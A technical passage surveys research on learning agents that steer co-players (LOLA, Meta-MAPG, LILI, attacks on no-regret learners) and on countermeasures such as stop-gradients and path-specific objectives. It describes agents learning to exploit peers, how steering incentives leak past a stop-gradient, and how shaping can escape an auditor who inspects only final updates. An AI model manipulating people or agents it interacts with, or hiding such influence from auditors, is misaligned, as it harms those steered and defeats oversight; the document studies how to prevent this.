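In an air hockey experiment, one robot arm blocked shots from another, the striker, which aimed away from the blocker's last position. A block earned one point, or two if it was on the left. Against the no-influence agent, the striker shot left, middle and right equally often. LILI got it to shoot left 41% of the time. The maximum was about 50%, because the striker never aimed at the same place twice in a row. LILI's average reward per interaction was 1.15 ± 0.05, compared with 1.0 ± 0.05 for the no-influence agent.

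Steering may not explain all of that difference. LILI blocked 91% of shots late in training. If both agents had blocked at that rate on every side, the extra left shots would have been worth only about 0.07 points, or half the gap. The rest would have to come from other causes, such as differences in blocking or in the small penalty for being far from the puck.

The driving results fit the causal criterion for an incentive. The other car moved into whichever lane the agent had last used, so the agent influenced the other car's strategy. But both lanes were equally useful to an agent that could predict the move, so the agent had nothing to gain by influencing that strategy. In Lunar Lander, the target switched sides on a fixed schedule, so the agent had no influence over it.

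Xie and colleagues also tested LILAC, an earlier method that models the partner's strategy as changing independently of the agent's behavior. In Point Mass it learned to go to the center of the circle, a safe choice for an agent that can't predict where the target will be. This is a reason to keep the agent's influence in the model and remove it from the objective, because the no-influence agent had to account for how its last move had affected the target to predict where the target was now.

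The prediction-only version also worked against a human expert who, like the robot, aimed away from the previous block. It stopped 29 of 40 shots, while an agent without an opponent model stopped 18. LILI was too brittle to play against people because it had learned to block with the edges of its paddle. This is only a pilot result, since the test used one human player and 40 shots per agent.

### The term that earlier meta-learning leaves out

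An agent may also keep updating its own policy while it plays. *Meta-learning* trains the initial policy so that these updates work well. *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues, 2017) introduced such a method for changing opponents and found that it adapted much more efficiently than reactive baselines when experience was scarce.

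Kim, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, showed which term this method omits. Suppose an agent $i$ and its peers play a batch of games, each take a policy-gradient step, and repeat. Let $\phi^i_k$ and $\phi^{-i}_k$ be their parameters after $k$ updates, $\tau_k$ the games they play with those parameters, and $G^i$ the agent's return. The gradient of the agent's return after $\ell+1$ updates, with respect to its starting parameters $\phi^i_0$, is

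$$\mathbb{E}\Big[G^i(\tau_{\ell+1})\Big(\underbrace{\nabla\log\pi(\tau_0\mid\phi^i_0)}_{\text{current policy}}+\underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{\ell+1}\nabla\log\pi(\tau_k\mid\phi^i_k)}_{\text{own learning}}+\underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{\ell+1}\nabla\log\pi(\tau_k\mid\phi^{-i}_k)}_{\text{peer learning}}\Big)\Big]$$

The current-policy term is the ordinary policy gradient for the games played before anyone updates. The own-learning term accounts for how the starting parameters affect the agent's own later policies. The peer-learning term accounts for how those parameters affect the peers' later policies, and closely resembles the term LOLA adds. Kim and colleagues call the method with all three terms Meta-MAPG.

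Al-Shedivat and colleagues' method, Meta-PG, has no peer-learning term because it assumes that the agent does not affect the opponent's learning. This was true in their experiments, where the opponent had trained against itself beforehand and each new round loaded its next saved version. The assumption fails when the opponent learns from its games with the agent.

A small zero-sum game from Kim and colleagues shows how training with Meta-PG can leave an agent worse off. The agent picks a number $x$ and earns $xy$, while its opponent picks $y$ and earns $-xy$. With a step size of 0.75, one update takes them to $x + 0.75y$ and $y - 0.75x$. If the agent starts at $x = 0$ and the opponent at $y = 1$, the agent moves to 0.75, the opponent stays at 1, and the agent earns 0.75. Meta-PG correctly predicts the opponent's updated number for a given $x$, but its gradient leaves out the effect of changing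 $x$ on that number. The gradient equals the opponent's updated number, so training raises $x$ until that number reaches zero, at $x = 4/3$, where the agent earns nothing. With the peer-learning term, training stops at $x \approx 0.29$ and the agent earns about 0.81.

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, Meta-MAPG's total reward over the sequence of updates was 13.77, and Meta-PG's was 6.13. Against peers unlike those in training, the figures were 11.12 and 7.60. The Meta-PG agent defected from the start, and its peer soon learned to defect too. The Meta-MAPG agent cooperated first, which encouraged the peer to cooperate, and then exploited it. In an ablation, Kim and colleagues removed one term at a time, and both versions did significantly worse than the full method. Without the peer-learning term, the agent could not properly exploit its peer's learning. Without the own-learning term, it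 anticipated the peer's learning but could not change its own policy effectively in response.

The peer-learning term made little difference when the two agents shared a reward. In a simulated running robot, where one agent controlled the front leg and the other the back, Meta-PG and Meta-MAPG performed similarly because the partner was already learning to do what helped both. Dropping the term therefore hurts performance most when the agents' interests at least partly conflict, which is also when exploitation is a concern.

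However, dropping it may not remove all credit for steering. When a peer updates on a sampled batch of games, the current-policy term multiplies the log-probability of that batch by the return after the update, so it can reinforce play that happened to push the peer in a profitable direction. This credit vanishes if the peer updates on exact expected returns, because then no particular batch affects the update. The Meta-PG agents still learned to defect, so the signal was apparently too weak or noisy for them to learn to steer.

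### A learner that does not steer can be steered

An agent that only predicts and replies follows a rule that a far-sighted co-player can learn and exploit. This danger is clearest in research on *regret*, the gap between what a learner earned and what it would have earned by always playing the best single action against the same co-player moves. A *no-regret* learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero however the co-player plays. Because regret is calculated with the co-player's moves held fixed, minimizing it gives the learner no reason to influence them.

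Fictitious play does not meet even this standard. A hider that keeps the same count as the seeker can predict the seeker's every choice and avoid it. The seeker then loses a point every round, when it would at least break even by always choosing the better of the two numbers. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, proves that every deterministic learner has this kind of weakness. Randomizing fixes it. In exponential weights, a standard randomized method, an action's probability grows exponentially with its total past payoff. By Hartline's bound, the method's regret in the seeker's game would be at most about 0.03 points per round over 10,000 rounds.

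A learner with low regret can still be steered. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) compares what a strategic player, the *optimizer*, can earn from such a learner with the optimizer's *Stackelberg value*, the most it could earn by publicly committing to one fixed strategy, possibly a random mixture, and letting the learner reply. The paper constructs the following game (optimizer's payoff first, with the paper's small positive payoff set to 0.01 here).

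| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The optimizer wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but if the optimizer commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Mid.

Now suppose the learner always plays the action with the best total so far, and the optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. During the first half, Left's total rises to 5, Right's stays at 0 and Mid's falls to −500, so the learner plays Left. After the switch, Left loses a point per round and drops behind Right within about five rounds. Mid gains a point per round but needs the whole second half to recover. The learner therefore plays Right for about 495 rounds, and the optimizer earns about 990. Deng and colleagues prove that the same strategy works on any *mean-based*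 learner, one that almost always plays an action whose past total is close to the best. Exponential weights is mean-based.

The learner ends with about 0, as much as any single action would have earned, so it has essentially no regret. But whenever it played Right in the second half, Mid would have earned one point more. *Swap regret* measures this loss by comparing what the learner earned with what it would have earned by replacing every use of one action with another. Here, swap regret is about 495.

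Deng and colleagues prove that the optimizer can't beat its Stackelberg value by more than a vanishing amount per round against a learner whose average swap regret shrinks to zero. The same limit holds for any no-regret learner if it has only two actions, or if the players' payoffs sum to a constant. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) shows that even in two-player zero-sum games, an optimizer that knows the learner's update rule can make the learner's regret about as large as the theoretical upper bound allows. For a fixed learning rate $\eta$, that regret includes a term proportional to $\eta T$ over $T$ rounds, so the loss per round does not shrink to zero.

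### Learners that resist

A learner can therefore protect itself without steering anyone. Hartline describes a general method for converting a no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret. According to *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025), a no-regret algorithm must have no swap regret to be immune to manipulation. The learner could also try to make itself harder to study. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) considers a learner that accepts a limited amount of regret to counter an optimizer's exploration.

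Protecting learners from manipulation is harder when there are several of them. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) show that an optimizer may still gain by manipulating a group even if every member has no swap regret. They imagine sellers on a marketplace whose owner sets the rules, and design algorithms that jointly protect the sellers without using any knowledge of what the owner wants. But all the sellers must follow the scheme and compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can provide both this protection and low regret in general games, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false.

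These guarantees cover only manipulation that depends on changing strategy over time. In hawk-dove, a player that always fights still makes a no-swap-regret learner yield, because the learner gets 1 for yielding and 0 for fighting. Resisting manipulation can also make both the learner and the optimizer worse off, as in the contract settings cited in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024).

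### The same model with a longer horizon

LILI and its no-influence version use the same kind of model, so comparing them also shows how easily steering can return. Extending the objective across interactions, without changing the prediction loss, was enough to turn an agent that predicted the target's position into one that trapped it.

A second case is a version of Kim and colleagues' Meta-MAPG in which the agent can't see its peer's parameters during training and estimates them from the peer's actions by maximum likelihood, a purely predictive criterion. The agent then simulates the peer's next update and calculates how its own starting policy would affect the result. This version performed worse than the one using the true parameters but better than Meta-PG. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) studies a similar arrangement, in which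 an optimizer receives a prediction of the learner's algorithm and uses it to compute a strategy.

Predicting a mean-based learner requires nearly the same knowledge as steering it. Deng and colleagues show that an observer can predict the learner's next move from essentially just the running total of each action's payoffs. The optimizer's own moves change those totals, so choosing the best sequence of moves becomes a control problem with the totals as the state.

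Prediction errors limit how well an agent can use its model to steer others. In a variant of Point Mass, the target reacted to the agent's behavior over several past interactions instead of just the last one. LILI's reward fell from −0.72 with one interaction to −1.74 with five and −4.49 with eleven, close to the −5.16 of an agent without a model. So improving a model for harmless reasons can also make it more useful for steering.

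Limiting what the opponent model predicts is not enough to prevent steering, so the restriction has to apply to the objective that trains the policy. The model in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) predicts the co-player's response to one of the agent's candidate actions, which is more useful for planning influence than a forecast of the co-player's behavior alone. But withholding such predictions would not have stopped LILI from learning to influence its partner. LILI's encoder supplied only a forecast of the partner's next strategy, and its policy learned by trial and error which behavior led to better interactions later.

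The objective can also reward steering if it rewards accurate prediction. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes a robot that estimates a person's strategy while deliberately steering the interaction towards situations where the person's behavior reveals most about their goal. LIAM's reconstruction loss trains only its encoder and decoder, so its policy gets no direct reward for making a co-player easier to predict. Rewarding the policy for accurate predictions would give it the same incentive as Krueger and colleagues' news recommender.

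## Blocking the gradient through another agent's update

An agent can steer a co-player by calculating how its own policy will affect the co-player's next update. LOLA does this with derivatives, so a designer can keep its forecast of the co-player and remove the derivative used for steering, which takes one line of code in most machine-learning software. This change stops the steering when the agents can compute exact gradients, but it also removes most of the cooperation that LOLA produces. It can fail completely when an agent learns from sampled rewards that arrive after the co-player has updated.

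### The parts of a LOLA update

Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, describe agents by their losses, which they try to make small, instead of by their returns. Let $L^1$ and $L^2$ be the losses of two agents and $\alpha$ their step size. Agent 1 predicts that agent 2 will take a naive step:

$$\Delta\theta^2 = -\alpha \, \nabla_2 L^2(\theta^1, \theta^2)$$

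Here $\nabla_2$ is the derivative with respect to agent 2's parameters. Agent 1 then tries to reduce the loss it would have after that step, $L^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2)$. For a small step this is roughly $L^1 + (\nabla_2 L^1)^\top \Delta\theta^2$, which is agent 1's current loss plus the change that agent 2's step would cause. Differentiating with respect to $\theta^1$ gives

$$\underbrace{\nabla_1 L^1}_{\text{own gradient}} + \underbrace{(\nabla_{21} L^1)^\top \Delta\theta^2}_{\text{forecast correction}} + \underbrace{(\nabla_1 \Delta\theta^2)^\top \nabla_2 L^1}_{\text{shaping term}}$$

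where $\nabla_{21} L^1$ means the derivative first with respect to $\theta^2$ and then with respect to $\theta^1$. Agent 1 moves its parameters a small distance in the opposite direction.

A naive learner uses only the own-gradient term. The forecast correction adjusts this gradient for agent 2's predicted update, so that agent 1 responds to agent 2's next policy instead of its current one. The shaping term credits agent 1 for changing agent 2's update. Its two factors correspond to the two arrows in the steering route $A \to Z_1 \to R$. The first, $\nabla_1 \Delta\theta^2$, measures how agent 1's policy affects what agent 2 learns, and the second, $\nabla_2 L^1$, measures how agent 2's policy affects agent 1's loss. The shaping term is zero if either factor is zero.

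Foerster and colleagues left the forecast correction out of their original rule to focus on shaping. Letcher (2018) restored it in *Stability and Exploitation in Differentiable Games* and got almost identical results in the same repeated games. Below, LOLA means the version with all of its terms.

The forecast correction and the shaping term both contain $\alpha$, and the update multiplies them by $\alpha$ again. LOLA therefore behaves almost like naive learning when steps are small. Letcher notes that an agent can avoid this by assuming its co-player's step size is larger than it really is.

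### Keeping the forecast without the derivative

A stop-gradient, written $\bot$, leaves a quantity's value unchanged but makes its derivative zero. PyTorch and TensorFlow, two common machine-learning libraries, provide it as `detach` and `stop_gradient`. Applied to the predicted step, it changes agent 1's objective to

$$L^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + \bot \Delta\theta^2)$$

Agent 1 still accounts for agent 2's predicted update, but treats it as a constant. Agent 1's update therefore keeps its own gradient and the forecast correction but drops the shaping term. Letcher and colleagues call this rule LookAhead. Zhang and Lesser proposed it seven years before LOLA, in *Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction* (2010), as a way to adjust to the other player's forecast strategy.

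LookAhead's assumption about timing is also more accurate than LOLA's. Agent 2 calculates its next step from agent 1's current parameters, so it can't respond to agent 1's new parameters until the step after that. LOLA's derivative treats the response as immediate. The shaping term is still useful because agent 2 will respond eventually, and if the parameters have changed little in the meantime, its response will be close to the one LOLA calculated.

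Both papers present LookAhead as a way to help agents converge, not as a protection against steering. A two-number game shows how the forecast helps. Agent 1 controls $x$ and has loss $xy$, while agent 2 controls $y$ and has loss $-xy$. The only equilibrium is $x = y = 0$. At a step size of 0.1, two naive learners circle this point, and their squared distance from it grows by 1% per step. Two LookAhead agents also circle it, but their squared distance shrinks by about 1% per step because each responds to the other's predicted position.

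Zhang and Lesser proved that LookAhead agents converge to a Nash equilibrium in every repeated game with two players and two actions, if the learning steps are very small and the forecast is short enough. The result also holds when one player uses LookAhead and the other is a naive learner. If the forecast is too long, the players can settle at a point that is not an equilibrium.

Letcher tested the rules on repeated matching pennies, which has the same payoffs as the seeker-hider game. Naive learners reached the equilibrium in none of 300 runs, LookAhead agents in 96.1% and LOLA agents in all of them. In this game, nearly all the benefit came from predicting the co-player, and the stop-gradient preserved that benefit.

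### Two riders on a tandem

Letcher and colleagues constructed a game in which the shaping term hurts both agents. Two riders sit on a tandem bicycle facing opposite directions. They pedal with forces $x$ and $y$, where a negative number means pedalling backwards. The bicycle moves smoothly only if the forces roughly cancel, but both riders find it easier to pedal forwards. Their losses are

$$L^1 = (x+y)^2 - 2x, \qquad L^2 = (x+y)^2 - 2y$$

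Let $s = x + y$. Each rider's own gradient is $2(s-1)$, so naive learners stop changing at any point on the line $s = 1$. At each of these fixed points, the two losses add up to zero. For example, both losses are 0 at $x = y = 0.5$.

With a step size of 0.1, rider 1 predicts that rider 2 will change $y$ by $-0.2(s-1)$. Rider 1's gradient rises by 2 for each unit of $y$, so the forecast correction is $-0.4(s-1)$. Each extra unit of $x$ lowers rider 2's predicted step by 0.2, and each unit of $y$ raises rider 1's loss by $2s$, so the shaping term is $-0.4s$. The totals are as follows.

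| Rule | Gradient for rider 1 | Zero when |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | $2(s-1)$ | $s = 1$ |
| LookAhead | $1.6(s-1)$ | $s = 1$ |
| LOLA | $1.2s - 1.6$ | $s = 4/3$ |

On the line $s = 1$, the LOLA gradient is −0.4, so a LOLA rider pedals harder, expecting its partner to ease off in response. If the partner also uses LOLA, it does the same, and the two settle only at $s = 4/3$. The average of their losses, $s^2 - s$, is 4/9 there, compared with 0 at the game's fixed points. Letcher and colleagues found this average loss in 300 training runs and describe the behaviour as "arrogant". Two LookAhead riders instead stop at $s = 1$.

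Smaller steps reduce the damage. At a step size of 0.01, the LOLA riders settle at about $s = 1.02$, with an average loss of 0.02, but they learn much more slowly. At step sizes of 0.25 or above, they never settle.

Two LOLA agents can also both gain by leaving a fixed point. Letcher gives a variant of the circling game with losses $xy - y$ and $-xy + x$. LookAhead agents converge to $x = y = 0$, where both losses are 0. At a step size of 0.1, LOLA agents settle nearby with lower losses of about −0.12 and −0.07. The stop-gradient would prevent this mutual benefit as well as the harm in the tandem game.

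### When only one rider steers

The LOLA riders do badly because each expects the other to give way. A naive rider does give way. Suppose rider 1 uses LOLA, rider 2 is a naive learner, and both use a step size of 0.1. Each step then changes their forces by

$$\Delta x = 0.16 - 0.12s, \qquad \Delta y = 0.2 - 0.2s$$

The total force stops changing at $s = 1.125$, where these two changes cancel, but the individual forces keep drifting indefinitely. On every step $x$ rises by 0.025 and $y$ falls by 0.025, so the LOLA rider's loss falls by 0.05 and the naive rider's loss rises by 0.05. If both riders start at 0.5, where both losses are zero, then after 100 steps the LOLA rider's loss is about −4.8 and the naive rider's is about 5.1.

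The naive rider follows its own gradient throughout. The total force is slightly too high, so it eases off, which would reduce its loss if its partner's force stayed the same. But its partner pedals harder and restores the excess. Steering also makes the two losses add up to 0.28 instead of 0, because the riders never get back to the line of fixed points.

With LookAhead in place of LOLA, the changes become $\Delta x = -0.16(s-1)$ and $\Delta y = -0.2(s-1)$. Both are zero at $s = 1$, so there is no drift.

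LookAhead still influences where on the line the riders stop. From $x = y = 0$, the LookAhead rider covers 4/9 of the distance to the line and the naive rider 5/9, so the LookAhead rider ends with a loss of 1/9 and the naive rider with −1/9. From $x = y = 1$, both riders must ease off. The LookAhead rider eases off less, so the losses are reversed. Two naive riders would each end with a loss of 0 from either start. The influence is a side effect of the LookAhead rider's slower movement, and it helps or hurts the naive rider depending on where they start.

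### What the stop-gradient costs in the prisoner's dilemma

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the shaping term leads agents to cooperate. Letcher and colleagues trained pairs of agents 300 times with each rule, using exact gradients, a discount factor of 0.96 and a step size of 1. As in Foerster and colleagues' earlier experiments, each strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating. The table gives Letcher's figures for pairs in which both agents used the same rule. SOS is a hybrid of LookAhead and LOLA.

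| Rule | Average loss per round | Probabilities matching tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | 2.00 | 20.3% |
| LookAhead | 1.93 | 24.2% |
| LOLA | 1.09 | 80.3% |
| SOS | 1.06 | 78.9% |

Permanent mutual defection gives a loss of 2 and permanent cooperation a loss of 1. An agent that always defects scores 20% in the last column, because tit-for-tat also defects after both players defect. LookAhead's 24.2% is therefore close to the lowest score we would expect from agents that learned to defect. LOLA improved on naive learning by 0.91 points per round, and LookAhead improved on it by only 0.07 points, about 8% as much.

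Forecasting helps little here because it seldom changes which action is better. LookAhead correctly predicts that an unresponsive co-player is moving towards defection, but defecting is the better reply whether that co-player cooperates half the time or never.

LOLA's shaping term favours parameters that make the co-player's gradient point towards cooperation. The co-player gains by cooperating only if the agent answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, so the shaping term pushes the agent to reciprocate. When both agents use the term, they usually learn strategies close to tit-for-tat.

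The stag hunt shows a similar loss. Two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can catch only together, and a hare, which either can catch alone. Each gets 2 if both hunt the stag, and a hunter who chooses the hare gets 1. In Letcher's runs of the repeated game, LOLA agents averaged 1.89 per round, LookAhead agents 1.58 and naive learners 1.63. LookAhead's forecasts of the other hunter did not help its agents agree on the better outcome.

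Most of the disadvantage of blocking the gradient disappears when the agents have identical losses. Letcher proves that the shaping term then equals the forecast correction, so a stop-gradient only halves the adjustment to the agent's own gradient. Consistent with this, Kim and colleagues found that including the co-player's learning made little difference when two agents jointly controlled a running robot.

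Shaping also produces cooperation between neural networks. In the Coin Game, which Foerster and colleagues used to test LOLA, a red agent and a blue agent move around a grid collecting coins. An agent gets one point for any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two points. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. This fell to about 60% when each agent had to estimate the other's parameters from its behaviour. Foerster and colleagues did not test LookAhead in this game, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain forecasting alone would have achieved.

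### A dial between LookAhead and LOLA

A designer can also let part of the derivative through. Letcher and colleagues propose *p-LOLA*, in which the agent multiplies the shaping term by a number $p$ between 0 and 1. The rule is LookAhead at $p = 0$ and LOLA at $p = 1$.

No fixed setting fully solves the tandem problem. At a step size of 0.1, two p-LOLA agents settle at $s = 4/(4-p)$, which is on the line $s = 1$ only when $p = 0$. With half the shaping term ($p = 0.5$), they still overshoot, reaching $s \approx 1.14$ and an average loss of about 0.16.

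*Stable Opponent Shaping* (SOS) therefore recalculates $p$ at every step. Let $\xi$ be the list of all the agents' own gradients, $\xi_0$ the list of their LookAhead gradients, and $\alpha\chi$ the amount that full shaping would subtract from $\xi_0$. The p-LOLA gradient is $\xi_0 - p\alpha\chi$. SOS computes two limits on $p$ and uses the smaller.

One limit prevents shaping from overturning the LookAhead update. If the shaping term points broadly the same way as $\xi_0$, this limit, $p_1$, is 1. Otherwise $p_1$ is the smaller of 1 and

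$$\frac{a \, (\xi_0 \cdot \xi_0)}{\alpha\chi \cdot \xi_0}$$

where the designer chooses $a$ between 0 and 1, and each dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. With $a = 0.5$, shaping can cancel at most half of the movement in LookAhead's direction.

The other limit phases out shaping near a fixed point. When the length of $\xi$ falls below a threshold $b$, SOS sets $p_2 = \|\xi\|^2$, which shrinks to zero as the agents approach the point. Otherwise, $p_2 = 1$.

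In the tandem game, Letcher and colleagues set both $a$ and $b$ to 0.5. At $s = 1.2$ the first limit is smaller, so $p = 1/3$. At $s = 1.1$ the second is smaller, so $p = 0.08$. The riders therefore reach $s = 1$, and their losses averaged 0 over 300 runs. In the prisoner's dilemma, SOS did as well as LOLA.

Letcher and colleagues prove that LookAhead and SOS converge to *stable fixed points* in all sufficiently smooth games, provided the agents start close enough and take small enough steps. At a stable fixed point, every agent's own gradient is zero and the losses satisfy a curvature condition similar to the one for a minimum. The proof also requires the matrix of second derivatives at that point to be invertible. With random starting parameters, both rules almost surely avoid *strict saddles*, which are fixed points that naive learners would move away from in at least one direction. LOLA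 has no such general guarantee because it may leave a fixed point even when it starts there, but Letcher proves that it converges locally in two-player zero-sum games and in games with identical losses.

These guarantees are about convergence, and agents can converge to a bad outcome such as mutual defection. Letcher and colleagues set the threshold $b$ to only 0.1 in the prisoner's dilemma to keep the agents away from poor fixed points, since a larger value would have turned shaping off sooner.

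SOS also gives a co-player limited protection from steering. In the one-sided tandem game, a rider using SOS would stop drifting once the total force reached 1, but would keep what it had already gained. In the prisoner's dilemma, Letcher found that $p$ fell to zero by the end of training, but by then the agents had learned to reciprocate. An auditor who examined only the final updates would find no shaping term, even though shaping had produced the policies.

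### How influence gets past a stop-gradient

Many learning agents use only the value of their reward and never differentiate it, so a stop-gradient on the co-player's update may not change what they learn.

The standard example is the *score-function* estimator, also known as REINFORCE. If $\tau$ is the sequence of moves in the games an agent played, $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability that the agent's policy gives to its own moves in $\tau$, and $R$ is its return, then

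$$\nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\big[\, R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau) \,\big]$$

The return is only a number here, so the agent also gets credit when the return is high because the co-player learned something useful from the agent's moves.

This is easy to check in the two-episode prisoner's dilemma where the co-player cooperates and then copies the agent's first move. The agent always defects in the second episode, so it only has to learn its first move. Suppose it cooperates in the first episode with probability one half, and increasing its single parameter raises that probability. The derivative of the log-probability of its first move is then +0.5 if it cooperates and −0.5 if it defects.

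| | First move: cooperate | First move: defect | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Return from the first episode only** | −1 | 0 | −0.25 |
| **Return from both episodes** | −1 | −2 | +0.25 |

For the top row, the average is $\tfrac{1}{2}(-1)(0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0)(-0.5) = -0.25$, so the agent learns to defect. For the bottom row, it is $\tfrac{1}{2}(-1)(0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-2)(-0.5) = +0.25$, so the agent learns to cooperate, but only because cooperation changes the co-player. The calculation contains no derivative of the co-player's update, so a stop-gradient on that update would not change any number in the table.

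Subtracting a *baseline*, such as the average return, does not help either. Agents often do this to reduce noise, but the baseline is the same whichever move the agent makes, so the average gradient does not change. For example, subtracting −1.5 from both returns in the bottom row still gives +0.25.

The same leak remains when a designer deletes the peer-learning term from Kim and colleagues' gradient and the co-player learns from sampled games.

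Noise can still prevent the agent from learning to steer, as it may have done for the Meta-PG agents. If the co-player averages over 1,000 episodes before each update, the agent's behaviour in one episode accounts for only about a thousandth of the data behind that update. The agent has to detect this small effect in a return that also depends on the other 999 episodes. But a designer who relies on noise is assuming that the agent has too little data, and more training or a better estimator could let the agent detect the effect and learn to steer.

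*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) introduces an unbiased policy gradient estimator that needs no higher derivatives and accounts for co-players learning from many noisy trials. The agents use sequence models, neural networks that process long histories, to detect signs of how their co-players are learning. Unlike LOLA, this method does not differentiate through a predicted update, so there is no such derivative for a stop-gradient to block. The same is true of M-FOS, which learns by trial and error across many co-player updates, and of Advantage Alignment, which steers co-players by changing the weights in an ordinary policy gradient.

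To close the leak, a designer has to control which rewards count towards which moves. One option is to score each move only by rewards received before the co-player's next update, as in the top row of the table. Another is to estimate LookAhead from samples. The agent predicts the co-player's next policy, plays new games against that fixed prediction, and uses the returns to adjust only its moves in those new games. It must leave out the log-probabilities of the earlier games that produced the prediction, because including them would again give the agent credit for how those games changed the co-player's policy.

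## Scoring actions as if the other agent were unaffected

A path-specific objective changes the agent's reward by scoring its actions as if they had not affected the co-player. Steering the co-player therefore adds nothing to the score, whichever algorithm maximises it. A stop-gradient instead keeps the original reward and blocks one of its derivatives. The drawbacks of a path-specific objective are that the agent ignores the harm it brings on itself by provoking a co-player, and that designers have to work out what the co-player would have learned from games that never took place.

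### How the score is built

The idea goes back to *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016), in which Jessica Taylor formalised a suggestion by Chris Olah. In the post's example, an AI maximises a reward signal but ignores any effect it has on the source code that produces the signal, so it has no reason to rewrite the code. Farquhar and colleagues extended the idea to environments with many steps.

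They split the state of the environment into a delicate part $Z$ and a robust part $S$. Apart from being hard to reward well, a part of the state may be delicate because the law forbids influencing it, as with some market prices, or because the designer wants to keep roles separate, much as judges apply the law without regard to political consequences. The agent then scores a candidate action $a$ as follows:

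1. Choose a default action $\bar a$, and a policy $\pi$ that the agent expects to follow afterwards.
2. Estimate how the delicate state would have evolved after the default action. Call this $Z_{\bar a}$.
3. Simulate what follows from the real candidate $a$, but with $Z_{\bar a}$ in place of the delicate state that $a$ would have produced.
4. Add up the reward.

Up to a constant that is the same for every candidate, the path-specific objective is

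$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,a,\,Z_{\bar a}}(\epsilon)$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ is total reward and $\epsilon$ stands for the random events. In the causal diagram, this removes the arrows into later delicate states from the agent's actions and from the robust state. The arrows from the robust state have to go as well because an action could otherwise reach the co-player indirectly, for instance through a scoreboard that the co-player learns from. The arrows out of the delicate state remain, and so does the information link. The agent therefore sees the co-player as it really is before each decision.

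Farquhar and colleagues give three ways to estimate $Z_{\bar a}$. The last column applies them to a co-player's learning state.

| Baseline | What replaces the delicate state | For a co-player |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The state that a trusted default policy would have produced | What it would have learned from an agent following that policy |
| State | The result of a rule for how the state usually changes | Its usual learning curve |
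| Fixed state | The present state | Its current policy, frozen |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled, but it requires simulating the whole system. Whichever baseline the designer uses, the substitute must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being scored, or the incentive to steer the other agent returns.

In this table's terms, a naive learner in effect uses a fixed state, and LookAhead uses a policy baseline whose default is the agent's own current policy. Farquhar and colleagues advise against a substitute that depends on the current policy because the usual convergence results then don't apply, and LookAhead did need its own convergence proofs.

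Changing the reward also removes the incentive to steer that a stop-gradient leaves in place. In the two-episode prisoner's dilemma, the agent trained with the score-function estimator learned to cooperate because the second episode's reward depended on its first move. If the default is cooperation, the substituted co-player cooperates in the second episode whatever the agent did, so the returns are −1 for opening with cooperation and 0 for opening with defection. If the default is defection, they are −3 and −2. The average gradient is −0.25 either way, the same as from the first episode's reward alone. This works only if the second episode's reward comes from the simulation, because the reward from the real second episode would still reflect the agent's influence.

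### The ice-cream and the river

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent trying to reach an ice-cream before it melts. The short route is much better than the long one, but a person is standing on it. The person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| **Long way** | Reward 1, game ends | Reward 1, game ends |
| **Short way** | Nothing happens | Reward 10, game ends |
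| **Barge** | Person falls into the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

A standard agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short way and earns 10. This would have scored −1 if the designer had known to subtract 11 for pushing. The path-specific agent scores its actions as if the person stayed on the path, which makes the short way worth nothing. It therefore takes the long way and earns 1, with or without the penalty.

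The agent still reacts if the person ends up in the river for some other reason. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by making the agent take a random action one time in ten. Sometimes it barged by accident and then took the short way, because the person was actually in the river. Its average reward rose to 1.43, or 0.9 after subtracting the penalty. The difference of 0.53 implies an accidental barge in roughly one run in twenty. An agent that ignored the person's position would have done worse, since it would have incurred the penalty without taking the short way. A commenter on Taylor's post had asked for much the same thing, an agent that reacts to events connected with a channel but does not try to influence the channel.

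The objective can treat a co-player's learning state the same way as the person's position. In hawk-dove, the agent will fight and take the resource if the co-player already gives way, but it will not fight to make the co-player give way.

### Side effects on a learner

Farquhar and colleagues call a delicate state *stable* when accidental influence does little harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet.

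Their second experiment tests the method without stability. It uses Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, in which readers grow more interested in whatever topics they see. They treated readers' preferences as delicate and how often readers returned as robust, since building loyalty through good service is legitimate. Over 100 random seeds, all three baselines reduced the drift in preferences, the policy baseline by slightly more than the others. Accuracy and loyalty were about the same as without the change, and training took less than 15% longer.

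But readers' preferences still drifted, although the objective had removed the system's incentive to change them. They drifted somewhat even when the system recommended topics at random, because readers came to like whatever they saw. Accurate recommendations sped up the drift because an accurate system repeatedly shows the same reader the same topic.

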